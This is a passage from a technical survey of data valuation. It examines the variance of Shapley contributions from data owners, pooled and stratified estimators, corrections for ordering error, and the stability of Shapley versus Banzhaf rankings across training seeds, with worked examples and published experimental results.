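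In the variance game, an owner alone has a variance of 16/64 and the pair has 12/64, so each owner's Shapley value is 6/64. The two values add up to the variance of the total, 12/64. The variances of the two shares add up to more, 22/64, because the shares have a covariance of −5/64. When one owner's share is high, the other's tends to be low.

Kargin's measure is 1/4 when both owners draw 1, because owner 1 then adds either 1 or 0 depending on the order. It is zero in the other three rows, so its average is 4/64. A single marginal contribution, from one random ordering of one random draw, has a variance of 11/64 + 4/64 = 15/64. An analyst who took one ordering per draw and treated the results as exact shares would therefore report a variance of 15/64 on average.

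The variance of 11/64 in owner 1's share comes partly from its own draw and partly from owner 2's. If owner 1 draws 0, its share is 0 whatever owner 2 draws. If owner 1 draws 1, its share is 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, so it averages 3/4. The variance between these two averages, 0 and 3/4, is 9/64, which is the part due to owner 1's draw. The remaining 2/64 comes from owner 2's draw, which can still change owner 1's share after owner 1's records are fixed.

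Even this split involves a choice. Averaged over owner 1's draw, owner 1's share is 1/2 when owner 2 draws 0 and 1/4 when owner 2 draws 1. The variance between those averages is 1/64. The other 1/64 comes from the combination of the two draws, because owner 2's draw affects owner 1's share only if owner 1 has drawn a 1. That part could equally be attributed to owner 1.

Changing owner 2's source has a larger effect. If owner 2 always draws 0, owner 1's share equals its own draw and has a variance of 16/64. If owner 2 always draws 1, owner 1's share is half its own draw, and the variance falls to 4/64. Owner 2's data is not random in either case, and owner 1's source stays the same. Correlation between the draws also affects the mean and variance. If the two owners always draw the same number, perhaps because they sample the same patients, owner 1's share has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of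 4/64. If they always draw opposite numbers, the mean is 1/2 and the variance is 16/64.

Unless contributions are additive, the variance of an owner's contribution therefore depends on the group, the sampling plan and the utility, and it is misleading to call it a property of that owner alone. Jia and Pei suggested that owners could use the variance to judge how stable their valuations are, and that buyers could use it to tell a lasting contribution from a lucky sample. Both uses are reasonable while the group stays the same. But a hospital could not use a variance of 11/64 from one market to certify the consistency of its records in another. A valuation should at least name the other owners and state how many records each one draws.

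The variance of a payment also depends on the contract. Under the scheme of Suijs and colleagues, the two owners could each take an expected payment of 3/8 and half the risk, so each would receive half the realised utility. The mean is still 3/8, but the variance drops from 11/64 to 3/64. However, an owner who draws 0 while the other draws 1 receives 1/2 for data that added nothing. Payments in a given round therefore no longer reflect each owner's contribution, which may suit two hospitals that want a steady income but would make the payments useless to an auditor.

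### Valuing one point against a background distribution

Ghorbani and colleagues also treated the Shapley value as a random variable, but they fixed the thing being valued. Their distributional Shapley value belongs to a single data point z. One draws m − 1 other points independently from a background distribution D, calculates z's Shapley value in the resulting dataset of m points, and averages over all such draws:

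ν(z) = E[ φ(z; B ∪ {z}) ], with B containing m − 1 random points from D.

They proved that this equals the expected gain in utility from adding z to a random set from D whose size is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m − 1. An analyst can therefore estimate it without calculating the full Shapley value for each dataset, by drawing a size, drawing a set of that size, and training with and without z.

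Averaging also makes the value more stable. Suppose that, for each dataset size, replacing one training point with another changes the utility by at most a constant times the distance between the points. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that the distributional values of two points then differ by at most an average of these constants times that distance. Similar points receive similar values, and a small change in D has a limited effect. A point's value in one particular dataset does not have this guarantee in general.

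For some simple models, the average has an explicit formula. *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values* (Kwon, Rivas and Zou, 2020) derives one for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. A point's value depends only on its squared error relative to the true line and on how far its inputs lie from the centre of the distribution, measured relative to their spread. Of two points at the same distance from the centre, the one with the larger error is worth less. The formula avoids fitting a regression to every sampled dataset, which made the calculation several orders of magnitude faster. It requires assigning a utility of zero to datasets below a minimum size, which must exceed the number of input variables by at least three.

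The two-owner example shows how this approach differs from Jia and Pei's. With m = 2 and D producing 0 or 1 with equal probability, the distributional value of a 1 is 3/4 and that of a 0 is zero. These are the averages found above by fixing owner 1's draw. Averaging them over that draw gives 3/8, the owner's expected contribution. But the variance of the distributional values is 9/64, and using it as the variance of the contribution would miss the 2/64 due to owner 2.

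Distributional Shapley also assumes that all the other data come from one background distribution, whereas Jia and Pei give each owner its own. A children's hospital and a cancer centre draw patients from different populations, and combining these into a single mixture would lose the information about which hospital supplied which records. Adding up the values of a hospital's records is also unreliable, because the value of a group that acts as one player can differ from the sum of its members' separate values.

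Ghorbani and colleagues reported only the mean because they wanted a value that did not depend on one particular dataset. This suits a broker who must set prices before seeing the buyers' data. In their simulated market, the broker sold 100 or 500 points to buyers who already held the same number. The broker's distributional values were approximately unbiased estimates of what the points were worth to the buyers, and the broker's and buyers' values for the whole set roughly agreed. The rank correlation for individual points was generally high, but sometimes only about 0.6. Part of that disagreement may be estimation error, since the buyers used truncated Monte Carlo sampling. The rest is expected even with exact calculations, because each buyer has one dataset and the broker's price is an average over many.

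## Hospitals that supply random samples: estimating the mean and variance

Jia and Pei designed their estimators to measure how much a hospital's payment will change from one round to the next, which a price averaged over many datasets does not measure. In their example, a developer wants to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. Privacy rules, licences and access limits prevent hospitals from sending whole databases, so each one answers a query with a random batch of 500 de-identified records. The market's operator pays the hospitals according to the Shapley values of their batches, so the payments change with every query.

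For each hospital, the operator has to estimate the mean and variance of its contribution when every hospital sends 500 records. The operator can calculate both with formulas if the utility is additive, but has to simulate many rounds for most trained models.

### New records for every game

Jia and Pei's baseline method puts permutation sampling inside a loop over data draws:

1. Draw a batch of records at random from every owner's source. These records stay fixed for the rest of the game.
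2. Estimate every owner's share in that game by permutation sampling, with a set number of random orderings.
3. Repeat with new records for many games. The average of an owner's estimated shares is the estimate of its expected contribution, and their sample variance is the estimate of its contribution variance.

With ten hospitals, 500 records each, 200 games and 100 orderings per game, the operator needs 10 × 500 × 200 = 1,000,000 fresh records. It also needs 10 × 200 × 100 = 200,000 utility evaluations, each of which requires training and scoring a model.

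As with a fixed dataset, the operator could instead calculate exact shares by training one model for each coalition. Each game has 1,023 non-empty coalitions, so this would take 204,600 evaluations in total, almost the same as 100 orderings per game. In experiments with ten owners, Jia and Pei used up to 1,000 orderings per game, which by this count would take about ten times as many evaluations as the exact calculation.

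The number of games matters more for the variance than for the mean. If the shares are exact, the standard error of the mean with 200 games is 7% of the share's standard deviation. Jia and Pei also give the sampling error of the estimated variance, which depends on how heavy the tails of the share's distribution are. For a normally distributed share, the relative standard error with G games is √(2/(G − 1)), which is 10% with 200 games, 20% with 50 and 82% with 4.

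### Two games with two orderings each

Jia and Pei illustrate the baseline with three owners, two games and two orderings per game. In the first ordering of game 1, the utility rises from 0 to 2, then 5, then 9 as owners 1, 2 and 3 join, so their credits are 2, 3 and 4. Credits in the other orderings are calculated the same way.

| Game | Order of joining | Owner 1 adds | Owner 2 adds | Owner 3 adds |
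|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | Average | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Average | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Averaging the two games gives estimated means of (2.25, 2.75, 3.50). With two games, the sample variance is half the squared difference between the two averages, or (0.125, 1.125, 2.000).

These variances are too high on average because, as Jia and Pei acknowledge, they include the error from using only two of the six orderings in each game. In *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, Zhang and Chen (2026) prove a formula for this excess that applies to any simulation with an outer and an inner loop. Here the outer loop draws games and the inner loop draws orderings. The excess is the variance of an owner's credit across orderings of the same game, averaged over games and divided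 by the number of orderings used per game. In the earlier example of two owners who each draw 0 or 1, the contribution variance is 11/64 and the average variance over orderings is 4/64. An analyst who used two orderings per game would therefore report 13/64 on average.

The spread of the credits within each game makes it possible to estimate the excess and subtract it. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, gives an unbiased estimator of this kind, which Sun and colleagues had introduced. When every game has the same number of orderings, it reduces to

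corrected variance = (sample variance of the game averages) − (average sample variance within games) / (orderings per game).

The new calculation below applies this formula to the three-owner example, using the published credits. Jia and Pei did not make this correction.

| | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between the two game averages | 0.125 | 1.125 | 2.000 |
| Variance of the credits within game 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
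| Variance of the credits within game 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two rows above, divided by 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| Corrected variance | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

Owner 1's estimate is negative because its two game averages differ by less than the orderings alone would typically produce. The data therefore give no evidence of variance between draws for that owner, but two games are far too few to show that the variance is zero. Even for owner 3, if the game averages were normally distributed, a 95% interval for their variance before the correction would run from 0.4 to about 2,000. Since a true variance can't be negative, an operator could publish owner 1's as zero, but should keep the −0.5 when averaging over many owners or repetitions. Replacing only the negative values with zero would make the average too high again.

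Goda's estimators show why the subtraction works. Two independent orderings of one game share the same data draw but have separate ordering errors, so the covariance across games between the first credit and the second estimates the variance due to the draw alone. In the example, pairing the credits in the order listed gives covariances of (0, 1, 1.5). Which ordering counts as the first is arbitrary, and swapping the two in game 2 gives (−1, 0, 2). The two results average to (−0.5, 0.5, 1.75), which equals the corrected variances.

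The correction also changes how an operator should divide its computation between games and orderings. Zhang and Chen show that without it, the best number of orderings per game grows with the cube root of the total budget, and the squared error is inversely proportional to the budget to the power of 2/3. With the correction, a fixed number of orderings per game is enough, and the squared error is inversely proportional to the budget itself. Eight times as many evaluations would therefore divide the squared error by four without the correction and by eight with it. But this budget includes only evaluations. In the hospital market, each new game also requires 5,000 fresh records, while another ordering requires none. If records are expensive and models are cheap to train, the operator should instead calculate exact shares for a small number of games.

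The formula assumes that the orderings within a game are independent. Zhang and Chen found that Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads samples evenly instead of drawing them independently, can undermine the correction. Pairing each ordering with its reverse would cause a similar problem, but the operator could avoid this by treating each pair's average as a single credit.

### Reusing a pool of records

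The pooled method uses fewer fresh records because each owner supplies one larger pool at the start. For every game, the operator uses bootstrapping, which means drawing a batch from each owner's pool at random, with replacement, and then estimates the shares as before. Jia and Pei recommend a pool at least five times as large as the batch. If ten hospitals each supply a pool of 2,500 records, the operator needs 25,000 fresh records instead of a million, however many games it runs. The number of utility evaluations per game stays the same.

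If each hospital returns only 500 records per query, filling the pool takes five queries. Drawing with replacement repeats some records within a batch. A batch of 500 from a pool of 2,500 contains about 453 different records on average, so the model is trained on slightly less data than it would be in a real round.

A more serious problem is that every game depends on the same pools. Suppose that a hospital's share averages 18 over fresh draws, but its pool happens to contain unusually informative patients, and games drawn from the pools average 20. Running more games brings the estimate closer to 20, not 18. With another set of pools, it might approach 17. Jia and Pei express this with the law of total variance. For a game drawn from randomly chosen pools,

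Var(share) = E[ variance between games from the same pools ] + Var( average share for given pools ).

The sample variance over games from one set of pools estimates only the variance inside the first term. It does not capture the second term, the between-pool variance, because the pools never change. Jia and Pei prove that the sample mean and variance are unbiased estimates of the mean and variance over games drawn from the given pools. Those values approach the mean and variance for fresh draws only as the pools grow, and only if bootstrapping works for the utility in question.

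The omission affects the standard error of the mean more than the contribution variance. Take an additive game in which an owner's share is the average of 128 records from a very large source, and let σ² be the variance of a single record. The contribution variance is σ²/128. The variance between games bootstrapped from a pool of 512 records is, on average, within 0.2% of this. But an analyst who treated 200 of these games as independent would report a squared standard error of σ²/25,600 for the mean. The variance of the pool's average alone is σ²/512, 50 times as large, so the reported standard error would be about seven times too small.

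### Different batch sizes for different owners

The stratified pooled method starts from the same pools but gives more records per game to owners whose data vary more. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each measured variable, divide the variance in an owner's pool by the variance in all the pools combined. Add up these ratios to get the owner's score.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
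3. Give every owner half the standard batch size. Distribute the remaining records in proportion to the scores, up to a cap for each owner, so that the total per game stays the same.
4. Draw batches of these sizes from the pools and estimate the shares as before.

The method needs the same number of fresh records and utility evaluations as the pooled method, and calculating the scores adds little computation. The method has little in common with the stratified sampling of coalition sizes described earlier, which reduces error within one fixed game.

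Changing the batch sizes also changes the game. If every hospital sends 500 records, an estimate that uses 250 from one and 800 from another applies to a different market. In an additive game, cutting a hospital's batch from 500 to 250 doubles the variance of its contribution. Jia and Pei convert the result back to the standard batch size in their additive experiment, where the conversion is simple, but no such simple conversion exists for a regression or a neural network. The scores also measure how much the records vary, not how much that variation affects the model, so a hospital with very diverse patients could receive the largest batch even if the diversity were unrelated to readmission.

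### Wine Quality: ten owners and small sources

Jia and Pei's main experiment on real data used 4,898 white wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. They did not test the methods on hospital data. They divided a training set of 3,429 wines among ten owners by alcohol content, from weakest to strongest. Each owner held between 227 and 450 records and contributed 60 to each game. The model was a linear regression, and its utility was 1/(1 + mean squared error) on the other 1,469 wines.

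They also ran a synthetic test in which ten owners supplied points from different stretches of a curve and the model predicted each value from the nearest point. In both tests, they repeated the whole procedure several times and measured how much the estimates varied between these repetitions, which they called replications.

With 100 orderings per game, increasing the number of games from 10 to 200 reduced the variance of the estimated mean by 94.9% on the synthetic data and 93.9% on the wine data. Each new game brings new orderings as well as a new data draw, so adding games averages out the variation from both. The reduction therefore does not support Jia and Pei's conclusion that the data draw was the dominant source of variation.

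Jia and Pei's results for different numbers of orderings are more informative because they allow the ordering error to be separated from the contribution variance. Raising the number of orderings from 100 to 1,000 should cut the ordering error in a game's estimated variance to a tenth and leave the contribution variance unchanged. The variance of a single game's estimate is the variance of the estimated mean multiplied by the number of games. Averaged over the six numbers of games they tried, it fell from 0.00107 with 100 orderings to 0.00069 with 1,000 on the wines, and from 0.00091 to 0.00010 on the synthetic data. The wine figures imply a contribution variance of about 0.00065, so an uncorrected estimate of it would be roughly 60% too high with 100 orderings and 6% too high with 1,000. On the synthetic data, the orderings caused most of the variance even when there were 1,000 of them.

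The variance for the wines, 0.00065, is large enough to matter to an owner. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.025. The utility can't exceed 1, so the average share of ten owners can't exceed 0.1. A typical owner's payment would therefore vary from round to round by at least a quarter of the average payment.

To test the pooled methods against a baseline, Jia and Pei limited each to 2,500 records. The baseline used 600 records per game, so it could run only four games. The pooled methods took at most 250 records from each owner, 2,477 in all, and ran 50 or 200 games. With 1,000 orderings and 200 games, pooling reduced the variance of the estimated mean by 90% and the variance of the estimated contribution variance by 98%. The stratified version reduced them by 87% and 97%.

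The next table compares the methods at the same number of games, again with 1,000 orderings. The baseline needs more records in each row, while the pooled method uses the same 2,477 in every row.

| Games | Records used by the baseline | Variance of the mean, baseline (× 10⁻⁵) | Variance of the mean, pooled (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 3.2 | not reported |
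| 50 | 30,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 120,000 | 0.36 | 2.1 |

The baseline's variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of games. The pooled method's variance stops falling at about 2 or 3 × 10⁻⁵, because the remaining error comes mostly from the pools. Its rise from 50 to 100 games is probably noise, since Jia and Pei used only five replications. The baseline's variance drops below the pooled method's somewhere between 20 and 50 games, or between 12,000 and 30,000 records, and is about a sixth as large at 200 games.

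The estimate of the contribution variance does keep improving as more games are pooled. Between 50 and 200 games, the estimate's variance across replications fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.5 × 10⁻⁸. The baseline needs between 100 and 150 games, or 60,000 to 90,000 records, to do as well. Pooling is therefore more useful for estimating the variance than the mean, at least by this measure of stability.

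A "fresh" record in these counts is one that comes directly from the source, even if the operator has seen it before. The ten owners have only 3,429 training records between them, so the baseline at 12,000 records has drawn each record about three and a half times on average. An operator that could keep the records would do better to buy all 3,429, which is only 38% more than the pools contain. It could then simulate any number of fresh games without between-pool error.

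The pools also cover 72% of the available data, including all 227 records of the smallest owner. Two pools that each contain most of a source can't differ much, so between-pool variance is smaller in this experiment than it would be for a large hospital. When estimating a simple average for an owner with 343 records, about the mean in this experiment, 200 games from one pool of 250 give about a third of the variance that four fresh batches of 60 give. If the owner had a million records, the two variances would be nearly equal. The rest of the improvement on the wine data presumably comes from combining the owners' batches in 200 ways instead of four, which helps when one owner's records affect the value of another's.

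Jia and Pei also varied the pool size between 180 and 350 and the batch size between 40 and 80. Compared with a baseline that had the same access to records, the pooled methods reduced the variance of the mean by 55% to 93%, so the advantage did not depend on one setting. But the largest pools contained 3,277 records, or 96% of the training set, so this is hardly a test of sampling from a large source.

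### Digits: ten owners with almost no overlap

The second real dataset consists of 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. Each of the ten owners held the training images of one digit, and the model was a neural network with two hidden layers. Jia and Pei allowed each method 3,000 draws from the owners. The baseline ran five games with 60 images per owner, while the pooled methods drew 300 images per owner and ran 50 games. Pooling reduced the variance of the estimated mean contribution by 53% and that of the estimated variance by 75%. The stratified method reduced them by 57% and 78%.

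These improvements are large in relative terms, but there was little variation to remove. A network trained without any sevens can't learn to label them correctly, so each owner's data lets the network label roughly the tenth of the test set that shows that owner's digit, whichever images the owner supplies. The baseline's variance of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ over five games implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points for a single game's estimate, while the average share is close to 10 points. An owner in this market could almost ignore which images were drawn, and five fresh games would be accurate enough for most purposes.

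Each pool again contains most of its owner's images. Each digit has only about 126 training images, so a pool of 300 must contain repeats. If the draws are random with replacement, the pool includes about nine tenths of the owner's images on average.

### A thousand owners in an additive game

The wine and digit experiments measure only how much an estimate changes between replications, so a method that always gave the same wrong answer would score perfectly. They can't measure accuracy because nobody knows the exact mean and variance. To measure it, Jia and Pei used an artificial game for which both are known. They varied the number of owners from 10 to 1,000 and gave each one a source of 5,000 numbers. A coalition's utility was the sum of its members' batch averages, so an owner's Shapley value was the average of its own batch.

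Each method could use 512 numbers per owner. The baseline split them into four games of 128, while the pooled method used them as a pool for 50 games. With 1,000 owners, the average error of the estimated mean was 0.0224 for the baseline and 0.0231 for the pooled method. The average error of the estimated variance was 73% lower for the pooled method, at 0.00088 compared with 0.00325 for the baseline. The stratified method gave almost the same results as the pooled one, and errors did not grow systematically with the number of owners.

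The result for the mean matches the additive formulas. The average of 512 numbers is equally informative whether an analyst divides them into four batches or pools them, and bootstrapping adds a little noise. For the variance, four games give only four observations of the share, while pooling lets the analyst use the spread of all 512 numbers.

This experiment resembles the case of a hospital with a million records more closely than the wine experiment does, because the pool covers only about a tenth of the source. It suggests that pooling large sources will improve the estimated variance but not necessarily the estimated mean. In other ways it is an easy test. An owner adds the same amount in every ordering, so using more than four orderings would not improve accuracy. No owner's data makes another's redundant, and the exact values could be calculated without training any models. The experiment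 shows that the procedure can handle 1,000 owners, but not that anyone could accurately value 1,000 owners of overlapping medical records.

### Fewer requests, but more models to train

Jia and Pei measured running time on a smaller version of the wine experiment, with five games, eight orderings per game and 32 records per owner. They ran everything on a laptop processor and added an artificial delay to each request. The baseline contacted each of the ten owners in every game, making 50 requests, while pooling needed 10.

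| Delay per request | Baseline | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 10 milliseconds | 2.0 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 50 milliseconds | 4.2 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Pooling more than halved the total time at the longest delay when both methods ran the same five games, but its lower variances under the 2,500-record cap came from running many more games. With 1,000 orderings, the baseline's four games require 40,000 utility evaluations, while 200 pooled games require two million. At about 3 milliseconds per evaluation, as in the timing test, the baseline would take two minutes and the pooled method nearly two hours. If each evaluation meant training a large network for an hour, the delay in fetching records would hardly matter, and the pooled method would take 50 times as long as the baseline. Pooling is therefore most useful when records are hard to obtain and models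 are quick to train.

### What a test on hospital records would need

The variances in these experiments include the effect of drawing other records but not the effect of training again with another seed. The nearest-point predictor and the linear regression always give the same answer for the same records. The digit network normally depends on random starting weights, but Jia and Pei fixed its seed before estimating any shares.

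An operator who varied the seed would have to decide whether the reported variance should include the seed's effect. If each model had its own independent seed, the effect would appear in the spread between orderings, and the correction for ordering error would subtract it. This design suits a utility defined as the average score over seeds. If the operator instead used one seed throughout each game and changed it between games, the effect would remain in the corrected variance, which suits a payment that depends on one actual training run.

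Suitable hospital data already exist. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses a US collection of about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 hospitals to study how well models predict deaths. For each of twelve hospitals with more than 2,000 stays, it sets aside 1,500 for training and 400 for testing. Twelve hospitals form 4,095 non-empty coalitions, so an analyst using a simple model could calculate exact shares for many draws. A batch of 500 would be a third of a hospital's training records, but a pool of 2,500 would exceed its entire training set, so a realistic test of pooling would need smaller batches or larger hospitals.

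## The same images and different training seeds: unstable rankings

In the wine and digit experiments, the seed stayed fixed while the records changed from game to game. When Wang and Jia instead changed only the seed, their rankings of single images by Shapley value hardly agreed from one run to the next.

### Five runs on the same 2,000 images

Wang and Jia took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and mislabelled 10% of them. The utility was the test accuracy of a small neural network. For each valuation rule, they sampled 50,000 training subsets and trained five networks on every subset, each with a different seed. This gave five valuations per rule that differed only in the seeds.

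The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. Wang and Jia plotted the estimates for 20 of the images, five of them mislabelled. Under both rules, the estimates varied between runs by far more than their size, and those for the mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those for the other 15.

They also measured what share of the images in the top or bottom k% stayed there in all five runs, and it was under 10% for any k up to 50. Random rankings would give a share almost as high at k = 50, since an image in the top half in one run would have a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of being there in the other four.

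### Small contributions and noisy scores

Shapley values add up to the full model's utility. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the average share of 2,000 images is at most 0.05 percentage points. Suppose the seed alone gives a network's accuracy a standard deviation of 1 point. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such scores, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Each ordering of 2,000 images uses 2,000 subsets, so 50,000 subsets cover only 25 orderings. Averaging each image's 25 contributions reduces the noise to about 0.28 points, which is still more than five times the largest possible average share.

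If the true shares varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and the noise in each run had a standard deviation of 0.28 points, the correlation between two runs would be 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.28²), or about 0.03. Neither standard deviation was measured, but noise of this size would be enough to explain the correlation of 0.038.

Leave-one-out has even less signal because it measures only what an image adds to the other 1,999, and training on those usually gives the network most of what it would learn from that image.

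### The Banzhaf value and its safety margin

Wang and Jia recommended another semivalue, the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf had used in the 1960s to measure voting power. It is the plain average of an owner's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other owners:

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight. With ten owners, the coalition of all nine others gets a weight of 1/10, but each coalition of four others gets only 1/1,260. Noise in a few heavily weighted scores can therefore change an owner's share substantially. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, 1/512.

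To compare semivalues, Wang and Jia defined a safety margin. Suppose that, at every coalition size, adding owner i gives a utility at least τ higher on average than adding owner j. The safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities that could tie the two owners or reverse their order. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in utility over all coalitions.

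| Rule | Published safety margin | With ten owners |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1) / √( Σ 1/C(n − 2, k) ), for k from 0 to n − 2 | 5.8τ |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) | 16τ |

Here C(n − 2, k) is the number of ways to choose k owners from n − 2. The published margins are all too large by a factor of √2. For leave-one-out, moving each of the two relevant scores τ/2 toward the other is enough for a tie, and that change has size τ/√2. The proof counts only one of the two scores in each such pair. The error doesn't affect the comparison between rules.

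Wang and Jia proved that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. The difference between two owners' values is a weighted sum of differences in utility. To reverse its sign with the smallest change to the utilities, an adversary changes those with the largest weights most. The margin is therefore proportional to the sum of the weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. A few other semivalues reach the same maximum by weighting odd and even coalition sizes differently, but there is no natural reason to do that.

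The definition assumes the worst possible noise, but the same ratio also matters for ordinary noise. If every score has independent noise of the same size, the rule with the largest margin guarantees the largest difference between two owners relative to the noise in that difference.

### Using every trained model for every image

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Much of this improvement comes from how Wang and Jia estimated it. Their maximum-sample-reuse estimator works as follows:

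1. Draw random subsets, including each image with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its score.
3. For each image, subtract the average score of the subsets without it from the average score of the subsets with it.

Every score then contributes to the estimate for every image. With a seed effect of 1 point, the difference between two averages of about 25,000 scores has a standard deviation of 0.009 points. The noise variance is a thousandth of that for the Shapley estimates. If Wang and Jia had instead trained separate pairs of networks, with and without each image, 50,000 networks would have given 12.5 pairs per image and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, making the Banzhaf estimates noisier than the Shapley ones.

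Wang and Jia acknowledged that their results depend on both the rules and the estimators, and said they had used the best known estimator for each rule. They also proved that this kind of reuse doesn't work for the Shapley value, because no way of drawing subsets makes the value equal to the difference between two plain averages. Drawing every subset size with equal probability fails because larger subsets are more likely to contain a given image, so the averages with and without that image would also differ because of subset size.

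The figure of 0.856 probably overstates how reproducible the ranking is. All five runs used the same subsets, so any error from the choice of subsets was common to all of them. If changing the subsets moved a score as much as changing the seed, the scores from two such runs would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if every image had the same true value. A fairer test would draw new subsets for each run.

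A ranking can be stable and still be poor. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, with 10% of the labels wrong, Wang and Jia flagged the 10% of images with the lowest values. About 22% of the flagged images were mislabelled under the Banzhaf value and 15% under Shapley, compared with 10% for a random choice. Banzhaf did better on eight of 13 datasets and Shapley on four, including a fraud dataset where Shapley scored 0.65 and Banzhaf 0.47.

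### When noise depends on the size of the coalition

Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, replied that the Banzhaf value is not always the most robust choice. In a weighted Banzhaf value, each other owner joins the coalition with probability w instead of 1/2. This gives leave-one-out when w is 1 and the utility of the owner's data alone when w is 0. Averaging over all w between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. The reuse estimator works for any fixed w strictly between 0 and 1 if each image is included with probability w.

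Their argument depends on a model of the noise. They assumed that the noise in a coalition's score is a product of random factors, one for each data point. A point has one factor when it is in the coalition and another when it is out. If these have variances a (in) and b (out) and covariance c, the most robust weight is

w* = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c),

provided that c is smaller than both variances. When a equals b, w* is 1/2, which is the ordinary Banzhaf value. When a is larger, adding data makes scores noisier, and w* falls below 1/2 to favour small coalitions. With a = 0.5, b = 1.5 and no covariance, w* is 0.75.

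Li and Yu called a rule robust if it keeps the spread of the noisy values small in the worst case. This ignores how far apart the true values are, so a rule could count as robust by favouring coalitions in which all the owners look alike. The safety margin has a different weakness, because it assumes the same minimum difference at every coalition size, although the effect of one more image normally shrinks as the training set grows. An analyst choosing w would need to know how the signal and the noise change with size.

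Li and Yu then valued 1,000 or 2,000 examples from each dataset with ten seeds, after giving 20% of them wrong labels. Five of their results follow, with rank correlations averaged over all pairs of seeds.

| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf | Best weighted Banzhaf | Its w | Best w for finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.581 | 0.680 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2dplanes | 0.256 | 0.839 | 0.950 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
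| gas | 0.063 | 0.729 | 0.959 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| letter | 0.197 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| phoneme | 0.325 | 0.588 | 0.783 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The ordinary Banzhaf value was the most consistent on only one of the 20 datasets Li and Yu listed. The comparison somewhat favours the weighted values, because they picked the best of 21 weights after seeing the results. The weight that gave the most consistent rankings often did not give the most useful ones. On the 2dplanes dataset, rankings were most stable with a weight of 0.80, but a weight of 0.05 was best at placing mislabelled examples at the bottom.

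Li and Yu fitted their noise model to real training noise, using only ten examples from each of two datasets. The fitted model gave a weight of 0.53 for both. This is close to 0.5, the weight that gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, so the noise model alone doesn't explain why extreme weights did best on larger datasets.

### Shares that no longer add up

Banzhaf values are more stable, but they generally don't add up to the full utility. They do in the earlier example, where both rules give A, B and C values of 18, 18 and 10, but only because those owners' data interact in pairs.

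Suppose instead that ten sources all contain the same harmful material, and that any one of them is enough to raise a model's rate of dangerous advice by 30 points. The Shapley value gives each source 3 points. A source adds something only when none of the other nine is included, which is one of 512 possible combinations, so its Banzhaf value is 30/512, or about 0.06. The ten Banzhaf values add up to about 0.6 instead of 30. Leave-one-out gives every source zero, and an auditor would learn little more from the Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values can also add up to too much. If a behaviour worth 30 points appears whenever at least two of three owners take part, each owner's value is 15 and the total is 45.

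Banzhaf values don't need to sum to the total if they are used only for ranking, as in crediting the top contributors or discarding the lowest-valued data, two uses that Diehl and Wilson mention. For payments, a market could rescale the values to match the total, but the scaling factor would depend on the utility, so an owner's payment for a whole test would no longer equal the sum of its payments for the separate questions.

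The Banzhaf value has another advantage when only the ranking matters. In tests with 100 training examples, Tamine and colleagues held the seeds fixed and changed the utility, and Banzhaf rankings were again the most stable.

### Expected performance as the utility

An auditor who needs shares that add up to the total can keep the Shapley value and use the expected score over training seeds as the utility. Wang and Jia considered this approach natural but computationally demanding, because it requires repeated training.

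Estimating the shares does not require repeated training on the same subset. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of utilities, so one run per subset, each with a fresh seed, gives an unbiased estimate. For a fixed compute budget, new orderings are at least as good as repeats, because they average out the effects of both the ordering and the seed. Even so, under the assumptions above, reducing the seed noise to 0.05 points would take 800 orderings, or 1.6 million trained networks, and the correlation between two such valuations would still be only about 0.5.

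Repeated training runs help measure the seed variance. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied a standard test of attribution methods, which correlates a method's predictions with the expected outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. Seed noise pulls this correlation toward zero, however many subsets the researchers use. Training two models per subset lets them estimate the seed variance and subtract its effect, much as in the correction for ordering error. They reproduced the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer training runs.

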